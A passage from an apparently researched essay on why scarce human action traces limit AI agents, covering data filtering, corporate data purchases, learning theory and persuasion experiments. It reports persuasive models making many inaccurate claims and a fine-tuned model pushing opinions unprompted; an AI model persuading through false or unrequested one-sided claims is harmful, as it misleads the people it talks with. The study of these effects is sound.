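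Employers also collect a great deal of data about their staff, but the examples in *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) would often make poor action traces. One employer tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments. Such data could show that she spent 40 minutes with a patient, but not how she read the blood tests or decided to change a dose. Software that measures productivity may therefore intrude on workers without recording much about how they do their jobs.

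Recording people properly is expensive. Gupta and colleagues had to write tasks, build a recorder, pay workers and review every demonstration, for tasks of only about 17 steps. A long professional task would need a more skilled worker and a reviewer who could judge the result. A developer may also pay for a human record and receive a synthetic one. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the work.

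These causes fit the pattern in the partial records. Traces are plentiful in chess, where sites record every move automatically and players have little to hide. They are partly preserved in software, where open-source programmers work in public with tools that save their changes. Records are hard to find for ordinary office work, where privacy matters more and few tools publish anything.

### How cleaning removes logs

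Some logs reach the web but are filtered out before training. The clearest example is C4, the 2019 corpus that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues describe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020). They kept a line only if it ended with a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They also deleted any page that contained a curly bracket, because these are common in code and rare in prose.

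These rules are sensible for collecting prose, but they remove much of what logs contain. Typed commands and file listings seldom end with a full stop. An error message might, so the punctuation rule could keep an error about a missing file and delete the command that caused it. Many tools also record actions in a format that uses curly brackets. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives `{"keystrokes": "ls -la\n", "duration": 0.1}` as an example of a terminal action. One such line would have removed an entire page from C4, including any explanation around it.

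Later rules are less severe but can still remove logs. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), who built DeepMind's language model Gopher, removed pages with too much repetition from its training data, including those where more than 30% of lines were duplicates. This rule removes menus and spam effectively, but it can also remove logs, because a person or program that retries a failing command produces the same lines repeatedly. Wettig and colleagues followed the cleaning rules of RefinedWeb, a corpus that borrowed some of its rules from Gopher.

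In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues dropped C4's punctuation rule because it removed about 30% of all tokens, and replaced it with a milder one. They kept the rule on curly brackets, which removed 2.8%. Most of that was probably web code and templates, but 2.8% is more than all the human material in the table combined. The rule could therefore have deleted more traces than researchers have ever recorded, and nobody appears to have checked whether it did.

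Developers compensate by adding separate collections of code, which don't go through the same filters. These collections restore programs but not necessarily the logs people paste into discussions. When Li, Allal and colleagues (2023) prepared GitHub issues for the first StarCoder model, they cut the middle out of long comments, and a comment of more than 100 lines is often a pasted log.

Even collections built for agents omit part of the record. Gupta and colleagues discarded synthetic traces that a model judged unsuccessful. The Qwen team removed cycles in which an agent produced faulty output, received an error and tried again. It also removed steps on phones, websites and desktops that didn't visibly change the screen, and largely excluded from the error calculation turns in which a tool merely repeated its input. These choices suit the team's goal of predicting how computers respond,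 and training on unchanged screens would have taught the model to predict no change. But examples of broken buttons could help a model learn when to stop clicking them.

Cleaning probably made the shortage worse without causing it. If logs of ordinary work were common on the web, some would survive in the many corpora with looser rules, and developers would have less reason to buy them.

### What developers now pay for

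Developers began spending heavily on private records of work in 2025 and 2026. The most direct case is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which the company announced to its American employees in April 2026. According to iTnews, the initiative's software would record mouse movements, clicks and typing in work-related applications, and take occasional screenshots. A Meta spokesperson said the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

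The employees' response shows why such records are scarce. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that, after a petition against the recording gathered more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the whole programme while it looked into security problems. Meta had trouble collecting the data even though it owns the computers and employs the people using them.

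Other developers buy records that already exist. SimpleClosure, a company that helps failed start-ups shut down, sells their code, emails and messages from the workplace chat service Slack. Forbes counted nearly 100 such sales in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. By October 2026, SimpleClosure's sales platform had handled more than 150 sales, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

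Larger archives have attracted larger offers. The data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a start-up, eight days after Warmly announced its sale. Warmly's founder refused, according to the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报's report *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). In August, Google paid $10 million for the data of Spirit Airlines, which had gone bankrupt. Newsroom America reports that the data included 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and employee records. But SmarterArticles' blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a later court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails.

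The total size of the market is uncertain. Protege, which vets and sells data, told 科创板日报 that it had handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Some brokers have claimed in emails to potential sellers that AI developers have spent more than $45 billion on private data, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers were trying to persuade companies to sell, so that number deserves little trust.

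These purchases are reasonable evidence that developers can't find enough material about real work on the public web. They would have little reason to accept the cost and legal risk of buying private messages if they could crawl equivalent material for free. The prices are weaker evidence. Google paid less than two cents per Spirit message, even by the lower count. The founder of one failed start-up expected less for its workplace records (about $15,000) than for its code, which sold for about $25,000.

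### Traces or tasks

Developers might want these archives even if their models never imitate the employees in them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own traces, and a company's old messages could supply realistic tasks and environments.

OpenAI's requests to contractors fit this account. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a WIRED report that the company asked contractors for documents and other files from past jobs. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* explains that each submission has two parts, the original request and the finished work. A manager's email and the resulting spreadsheet, for example, make a good test because a model can attempt the same job and a grader can compare the results. But such submissions don't show how the contractor did the work.

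The trade in simulated workplaces supports the same conclusion. Developers call these "reinforcement learning gyms", and Jacobs reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on them. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* reports that the company AfterQuery sells ready-made versions with names such as "Finance World" and "Tax World". In Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated business, says that real-world noise is necessary "to accurately test models". OpenAI says in a job advertisement that its agent training team builds environments and graders as well as data.

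Other evidence favours traces. Clubic reports that Sunset, a competitor of SimpleClosure, pays more for histories that connect well across different services. The example in 科创板日报 shows why this might matter. A support ticket records that an employee can't log in, a Slack conversation contains the engineers' theories about the cause, an email gives the solution, and GitHub has the change to the code. Together, these partial records come close to an action trace. But connected histories would also make a simulated office more convincing, so the higher price isn't conclusive.

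Of these cases, only Meta's programme is clearly meant to collect traces from people, since it records individual actions as they happen. The contractor submissions are clearly tasks. The company archives could supply either traces or tasks, and their buyers have not said how much of each they want. According to MIT Technology Review's account in Newsroom America, no company has published a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

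If developers mainly need traces, their spending supports the idea that missing records of action held models back. If they mainly need tasks with checkable results, a model may be able to learn the steps by practising, which would make the shortage of human traces in pretraining easier to overcome. Either way, the spending supports the composition premise, because the web is short of both realistic tasks with their surroundings and records of people completing them.

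## What learning theory predicts from the imbalance

Learning theory partly supports the premise that models become good at what their corpus contains. It gives reasons to expect a model to write persuasively before it can carry out long tasks, but a difference in frequency alone predicts only a delay, which more data can remove. A harder problem is that finished text leaves out what people saw before they acted, and more finished text doesn't supply that information.

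### Why frequent patterns come first

Pretraining reduces the average error over all T tokens in the corpus:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

As before, every token counts equally. Suppose, for simplicity, that predicting each token depends on one pattern. If pattern k accounts for a share fₖ of the tokens, and the average error on those tokens is ℓₖ, then the average error over all tokens is L = Σₖ fₖℓₖ. Reducing ℓₖ by 0.5 lowers L by 0.1 for a pattern that accounts for 20% of the tokens, but by only 0.000005 for one that accounts for 0.001%. Each training step changes the parameters to lower the error on a batch of text, so common patterns dominate the early changes.

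Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this difference. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or hasn't. If k is a unit's rank, from most to least used, the share of predictions that use it is

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A model needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a unit. A dataset of D examples contains about Dpₖ that use unit k, so the model learns the units for which Dpₖ is at least τ and misses the rarer ones. For training that passes through the data only once, Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a unit may be proportional to 1/pₖ.

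Suppose, using invented numbers, that one pattern fills 20% of a corpus, another fills 0.001%, and a model needs a million tokens of either to learn it. The model would learn the common pattern after training on 5 million tokens and the rare one after 100 billion, 20,000 times as many. Pretraining runs are often longer than 100 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion would include about 59 million tokens of the rare pattern. But if the model needed a billion tokens of each pattern, learning the rare one would take 100 trillion training tokens, far more than Olmo 3 had. The theory doesn't give the minimum for a skill such as recovering from an error, so we can't use it to predict how much later a model would learn that skill if examples are rare.

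The real imbalance may also be smaller than in this example. Promotion and reviews make up 20.7% of unfiltered web text, about 160 times the 0.13% estimated for the three sets of human traces, or a little over seven doublings. The ratio is unknown for the first fluent models, which came before those sets.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network must determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law. Small networks learned more subtasks as the data grew, roughly in order of frequency. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, although the average error over all subtasks fell smoothly.

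The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that called for similar changes to its parameters. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many other slopes. They also found that the error on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that a typical prediction draws on many units. They acknowledge that some units may depend on others, in which case frequency alone wouldn't determine the order in which they are learned.

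*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the error falls as training continues. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. A rare skill is still learned after the common ones, but the wait depends on its rank. With the slopes above, a 20,000-fold difference in frequency corresponds to a difference in rank of about 2,900-fold at −1.24 and more than 9,000-fold at −1.08, so the delay is shorter than in the quantization model but still very long.

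Developers could remove about 10 of the 14 doublings by raising the rare pattern from 0.001% of pretraining to 1% of a mid-training stage. Repeating a few traces may not be enough, however. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the minimum to unique tokens, so on its assumptions a developer would need enough different traces to reach it.

### The evidence from rare facts

The best evidence that frequency matters comes from factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. As the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to above 55%, or about three percentage points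 for each doubling.

Two checks count against the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of a sample of 300 "relevant" documents contained useful information, but that doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

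*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also describes abrupt shifts in what a model learns as the share of knowledge-rich text in its training mixture changes. It includes some reasoning tasks, but much of its material is factual, such as biographies from Wikipedia. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduces a set of reasoning questions about obscure subjects and notes that the earlier studies of rare knowledge it reviews all focused on memory for facts.

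The frequency argument suits facts because a model has to learn most of them separately. Reading about Dante's birthplace doesn't reveal where another poet was born. Skills carry over more easily. Someone who has learned to check whether a file exists before opening it can do so with any file. A model might learn part of this habit from program code, part from a manual and part from a detective story in which somebody checks whether a door is locked before trying to force it.

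In the quantization model, a skill's frequency is how often predictions use it, wherever they occur, so it is risky to infer a model's skills from the kinds of page in its corpus. Persuasion isn't a single skill, and thousands of advertisements may use the same few patterns. Action traces rely on reading, arithmetic and knowledge of software, which are all common elsewhere in the corpus. The rare part of a trace may be small, such as noticing that a step has failed and changing the plan.

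Rare skills can also be easy to overlook in testing. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare material. An agent could get a good average score on routine steps while handling unusual errors badly.

### What finished text leaves out

Persuasive text and records of work also differ in kind. Training a model to predict fundraising letters trains it to write them. Doing a long task requires a rule for choosing actions based on observations, such as which command to try after a certain error message, but finished text usually omits the observations.

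Suppose an expert operates a machine with two buttons, pressing A when an error appears and B otherwise. Errors appear in 30% of cases. A record lists the button presses but not the errors. A model trained on this record can learn that A makes up 30% of the presses, but it can't learn when to press A.

If the model copies the expert's frequencies, it presses B in 70% of the cases with an error and A in 30% of the cases without one, so it is wrong 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). It would be wrong less often if it always pressed B, but it would then fail in every case with an error.

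| What the imitator does | Wrong overall | Wrong when an error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's frequencies | 42% | 70% |
| Always presses B | 30% | 100% |
| Sees the error and follows the expert's rule | 0% | 0% |

A model that can predict button presses only from their frequencies can't reduce its average error on the button tokens below 0.61 (using natural logarithms), however many records it is trained on. The lowest possible error is zero if the records include the observations. A small number of records with observations can therefore be more useful than any number without them, which the frequency argument alone doesn't account for.

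The example exaggerates the difficulty because its record contains no clues about the errors, while real text often does. A manual may include the instruction "if an error appears, press A", and a model trained on it can apply the rule as soon as an error appears. A model may also be able to infer some missing observations from the finished product. The argument is strongest for rules that nobody wrote down, such as how the mechanic recognises a fault by its sound.

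### When a guess becomes evidence

Including the actions in the record can create a different problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew where the prize was.

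In this record, whoever opens a box finds the prize. A model trained on it correctly learns that the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. But when the model makes the choice itself, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still one half.

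The mistake is to confuse seeing an action with taking one. Ortega and colleagues use a notation from the study of cause and effect, in which do(a) means that the model chose action a itself. If θ is the location of the prize,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

The first probability is right for someone watching the expert, and the second is right for someone guessing.

Over many steps, the same mistake can stop a model from learning from failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing, the loss should cut the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own pull as the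 expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two effects double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in lever 3 after losing.

Each approach had three runs of 20 pulls. The model spent most of two runs on a wrong lever when it treated its own pulls as evidence, but had settled on the best lever by the end of each run when it didn't. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the mistake persists.

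Logs of real work could cause the same confusion. An engineer may restart a database after seeing on a dashboard that it has frozen, while the log shows only the restart. A model trained on such logs might restart a database on a guess and then continue as though the database had frozen. The mistake may interfere less with persuasion. A model that writes "our shelter is full" in a fundraising letter may go on as if this were true, but the letter could still raise money even though the claim is false.

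*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure that arises when the data contains a few expert attempts among many poor ones. Suppose 100 people try to fix a computer by editing a settings file. The five experts all succeed, but only about 10% of the 95 beginners do, so the overall success rate is about 15%. If restarting the computer works 40% of the time, a model that picks the action with the highest success rate in the data will restart it. That is the wrong choice if the model can edit the file as well as the experts. These numbers are invented, but troubleshooting forums probably contain a similar mix of experts and beginners.

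Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should learn about the world from the effects of its actions and not from the fact that it chose them. They call their training method counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done in the same situation. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the task continues from the action the model took. The model therefore sees the consequences of its own mistakes and learns how the expert would have responded to them.

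This requires an expert who is available during training. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone. More recordings wouldn't solve the problem, because even a complete set of possible sequences wouldn't show what each expert knew. The best traces would therefore include the person's reasons and everything they could see, as well as their clicks.

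The problem is often less serious in practice. A model that can learn the hidden fact from its observations doesn't need to infer it from its own actions. For example, an agent that can open the engineer's dashboard can check whether the database has frozen. Ortega and colleagues also note that standard reinforcement learning doesn't treat an agent's choices as evidence about hidden facts, so training with real consequences avoids this mistake.

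### What post-training can reach

If a corpus lacks complete examples of long tasks, post-training might supply the missing skill. Recent theory suggests that this depends on whether the pretrained model can already produce a good attempt now and then. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N]

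Here x is a prompt, π is the distribution of responses that the model should cover, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the probability that a response y drawn from π is at least N times less likely under the model than under π. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. If people give a good answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the answer counts as uncovered when N is 50 but covered when N is 1,000.

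The measure is useful because it corresponds to a simple method called best-of-N, in which a model writes N responses and a scoring program picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to work. They think reinforcement learning needs some form of coverage too, but say its minimum requirements are unclear.

Their main result concerns the model that best fits n training examples. With high probability, and up to constant factors,

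Cov_N(π̂) ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse

Both terms depend on how many different models the training procedure has to choose between, and they generally shrink as n grows. C_fine distinguishes between models that differ slightly, while C_coarse distinguishes only between those that differ a lot. Neither depends explicitly on response length, whereas the total next-token error can grow in proportion to it. A model can therefore have a large total error on long responses and still give good responses a reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues saw this in small models trained to reason about graphs.

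This seems encouraging for long tasks, but the proof covers only responses drawn from the training data's distribution. Chen and colleagues have to assume that successful responses to the task have some minimum probability under this distribution, and they see "little hope" for next-token training otherwise. The assumption is plausible for fundraising letters, but for long tasks outside software it comes close to contradicting the composition premise.

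The problem is worse on longer tasks because errors compound. A model that takes the right action 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If it is rewarded only for finishing the task, it has almost nothing to learn from.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified language model. If the model already gives the correct response a reasonable probability, training on final results can make it reliable with fairly few attempts. Otherwise, the number of attempts may grow exponentially with the length of the response. Checking every step removes the exponential growth. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences, but trying both choices at every step takes only 40 checks. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly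 one correct response, which isn't true of most real work.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show a similar threshold in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made little progress for about 40 training steps, but eventually learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. But Clay and colleagues argue that the limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards. They find that training with accurate partial credit, such as a score for how close the text is to the quotation, can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produced.

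Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a basic reinforcement learning method can make coverage exponentially worse during training, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. So a failure to learn a long task in post-training may be caused by the training method, and isn't by itself evidence of a gap in the corpus.

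### Combining skills learned separately

The strongest reply to the imbalance argument is that a model may not need complete examples. It could learn from forums how to read error messages and from manuals how to write commands, then combine the two skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a supporting experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could apply what they had learned in new settings.

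Qu's own experiment had mixed results. Three small models learned to perform two operations on a string of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. All three performed each operation almost perfectly. But when a problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning, by the number of examples of combined operations the model had seen.

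| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without combined examples, only Gemma improved. Qu found that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so reinforcement learning had some correct solutions to reward. The other two models needed combined examples, but 100 were enough for them to start improving.

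The results support the view that knowing the parts of a task isn't always enough to do the whole task. They also weaken the argument from quantity, since a few hundred examples in a later stage of training made up for having none before. But arranging two known operations is far easier than running a fundraiser, and larger models may combine skills more readily, so Qu's experiment can't show how many traces a real agent would need.

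### Persuasive text without results

Theory also predicts a weakness in models that learn persuasion from text, because the text rarely records whether it persuaded anyone. Next-token training treats a letter that raised a million dollars the same way as one that raised nothing. If nine letters in ten are mediocre, a model that matches the corpus will mostly write mediocre letters.

The corpus may still contain hints about the quality of persuasive text. People copy appeals that work, so successful phrases might become more common, though a phrase can also spread because it is easy to write. A prompt that asks for an expert's letter could steer the model towards better examples. Forum arguments show how people answer objections, but seldom whether anyone changed their mind.

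Under coverage theory, this weakness should be easier to correct than a shortage of traces. If one in 20 of the letters a model writes is excellent, a batch of 50 will include at least one excellent letter about 92% of the time. Since the model can already write excellent letters, a developer needs only a way to recognise them, such as readers' ratings or a measured change in opinion. Post-training should then improve persuasion quickly, which fits the large gains Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025.

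The model might have made those gains without advertisements or editorials in its corpus. It might have used encyclopedias, textbooks and ordinary conversation to learn how to explain and argue, then learned in post-training which of its arguments people found convincing.

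## Experiments on where persuasive skill comes from

No published study appears to have directly tested whether models learn to persuade from the persuasive text in their pretraining corpus, by removing that text and measuring how persuasive the resulting model is. Some researchers have varied the pretraining text, but they measured other abilities. Those who measured persuasion varied the model's size, post-training or instructions. The persuasion results suggest that a model can already persuade people fairly well before any training aimed at persuasion, but they don't show that it learned this from advertisements and opinion pieces.

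### Models trained on a single register

The closest work to the missing study is an ablation by Myntti and colleagues, who trained separate models on single registers of web text. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They then tried mixtures of registers and scored every model on nine standard benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
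| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| All registers, in their natural proportions | 45.7 |
| Instructional and descriptive mixture | 46.6 |
| The same mixture with opinion added | 47.5 |
| The same again with narrative and forums added | 46.4 |

Advertising produced one of the weakest models, ahead of only machine-translated text and lyrics. Opinion did much better. Myntti and colleagues rank it fourth among the single-register models, almost level with instructions. Adding opinion to the instructional mixture raised the average by about a point, while adding forums later lowered it, so the benefit probably didn't come from variety alone. But the researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so a one-point difference could be partly luck.

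The nine benchmarks tested science, general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and similar skills, not persuasion or agency. The closest to persuasion was a set of questions about social situations, and the opinion model did well on it. But scores on that benchmark barely rose during training for any model, and predicting how someone will feel after an argument is a very different skill from winning one.

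The results point to a difficulty in doing the missing study. If opinion text improves general ability, a model trained without it might be less persuasive only because it is less capable overall. The study would have to separate that effect from the loss of any skill specific to persuasion.

### Size, coherence and staying on topic

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, spring 2024) was the first large study of how persuasion changes with model size. It tested 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were then among the strongest available. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. Each of the 25,982 participants, all American adults, read one message from a model,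 one from a person or none, and then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by about 0.9 points with each doubling of the parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, though the larger step costs far more. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were barely more persuasive than some models a tenth of their size or less, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

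To find out why larger models did better, the researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for being about the right issue and one for arguing the right side. Models that averaged two points or less had no measurable effect on readers. Once the researchers took this score into account, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability, and the amount of moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict it either. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they couldn't assign scores to models at random, so some other property of large models could be responsible. Still, the simplest explanation is that small models were unpersuasive because they more often wrote messages that were illegible, off topic or on the wrong side.

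That reading gives persuasive text no special role, because a model can learn to write legibly and keep to a subject from almost any large body of prose. Models in the same family train on the same or similar text, so the larger ones generally did better without training on more advertisements or editorials. The number of parameters predicted persuasiveness much better than the total number of pretraining tokens did. This is only weak evidence against the imbalance explanation, because the total doesn't show how many of the tokens were persuasive.

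### What changes a conversation's effect

Like those 200-word messages, most persuasive text in a corpus is written once and isn't adapted to the reader's replies. In the 2025 experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a message it had written. The difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5.

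Three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference between its participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, participants who had talked with GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

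The design allowed the researchers to vary several things separately:

| Change | Added effect on opinion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | 1.6 | Higher in models with identical post-training; inconsistent in commercial ones |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing among replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
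| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Lower in the most persuasive models |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 | – |

Scale helped most clearly among open models to which the researchers had given the same general post-training. Among models post-trained by their developers, the estimated benefit was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computation, and it could have been zero. Post-training can have a large effect. The researchers assumed that the two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the gain they predicted from a hundredfold increase in scale. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which part of its post-training was responsible.

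The researchers also post-trained models specifically for persuasion. They first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiment, but this had almost no effect on its persuasiveness. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older and much larger GPT-4o.

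The same procedure added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from.

Instructions affected how persuasive models were, even without any training. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some better-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views at length before arguing). Personalisation, despite much public concern about it, never added more than a point.

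The common factor seems to have been information. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions. The link may not be entirely causal, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that makes more claims may also write longer or better-organised replies.

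When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones too. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when the model was told to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have added to the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

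These findings count somewhat against a simple version of the imbalance explanation. If models persuade mainly by producing many relevant facts, or claims that sound factual, then encyclopedias, news reports and government statistics may have contributed more to this skill than sales pages did. The weak results for moral reframing and deep canvassing also support this view, although models may just use those techniques badly.

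### Training on examples of persuasion

The failure of imitation is also some evidence against the explanation, because under that explanation models imitated persuasive text in roughly the same way during pretraining. But this evidence isn't decisive. Models wrote the persuasive side of those 9,000 conversations, so the examples may have contained little that a model couldn't already do.

A later and much smaller experiment, with 835 participants in five groups, reached a different result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on persuasive arguments made its texts change attitudes more, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Further training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments produced no further gain. The comparison model had previously been trained on conspiracy websites, so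 some of the improvement may have come from replacing that style of writing with ordinary argument.

Company tweets more closely resemble the commercial text in a web crawl. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets in which one tweet had received more likes than the other. Both tweets in a pair came from the same company, usually within 45 days of each other. The researchers trained a small model to turn the less liked tweet into the more liked one. It did better on their tests than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the skill carried over to websites and debates.

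This is the best evidence that marketing text can make a model better at persuasion, but the tweets came with a record of how readers responded, which an ordinary corpus mostly lacks. The training also came after pretraining. Likes are a poor measure of whether a tweet changed anyone's beliefs, since people can like a company's joke without wanting its product.

Reinforcement learning is another way to provide the missing response. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another model, using about 2,700 cases. Its persuasiveness improved significantly but stayed below that of frontier models. Since the audience was a model, the gains may not carry over to people.

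Fine-tuning can also change a model's willingness to persuade, which is easy to mistake for ability. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a model trained on harmless persuasive material began to take sides on questions where it had previously given a balanced answer, even when nobody had asked it to persuade. An experimenter comparing the model before and after training might conclude that it had learned to argue, when it had mostly stopped hedging. This is less of a concern in the 2025 experiments in which the researchers instructed every model to persuade.

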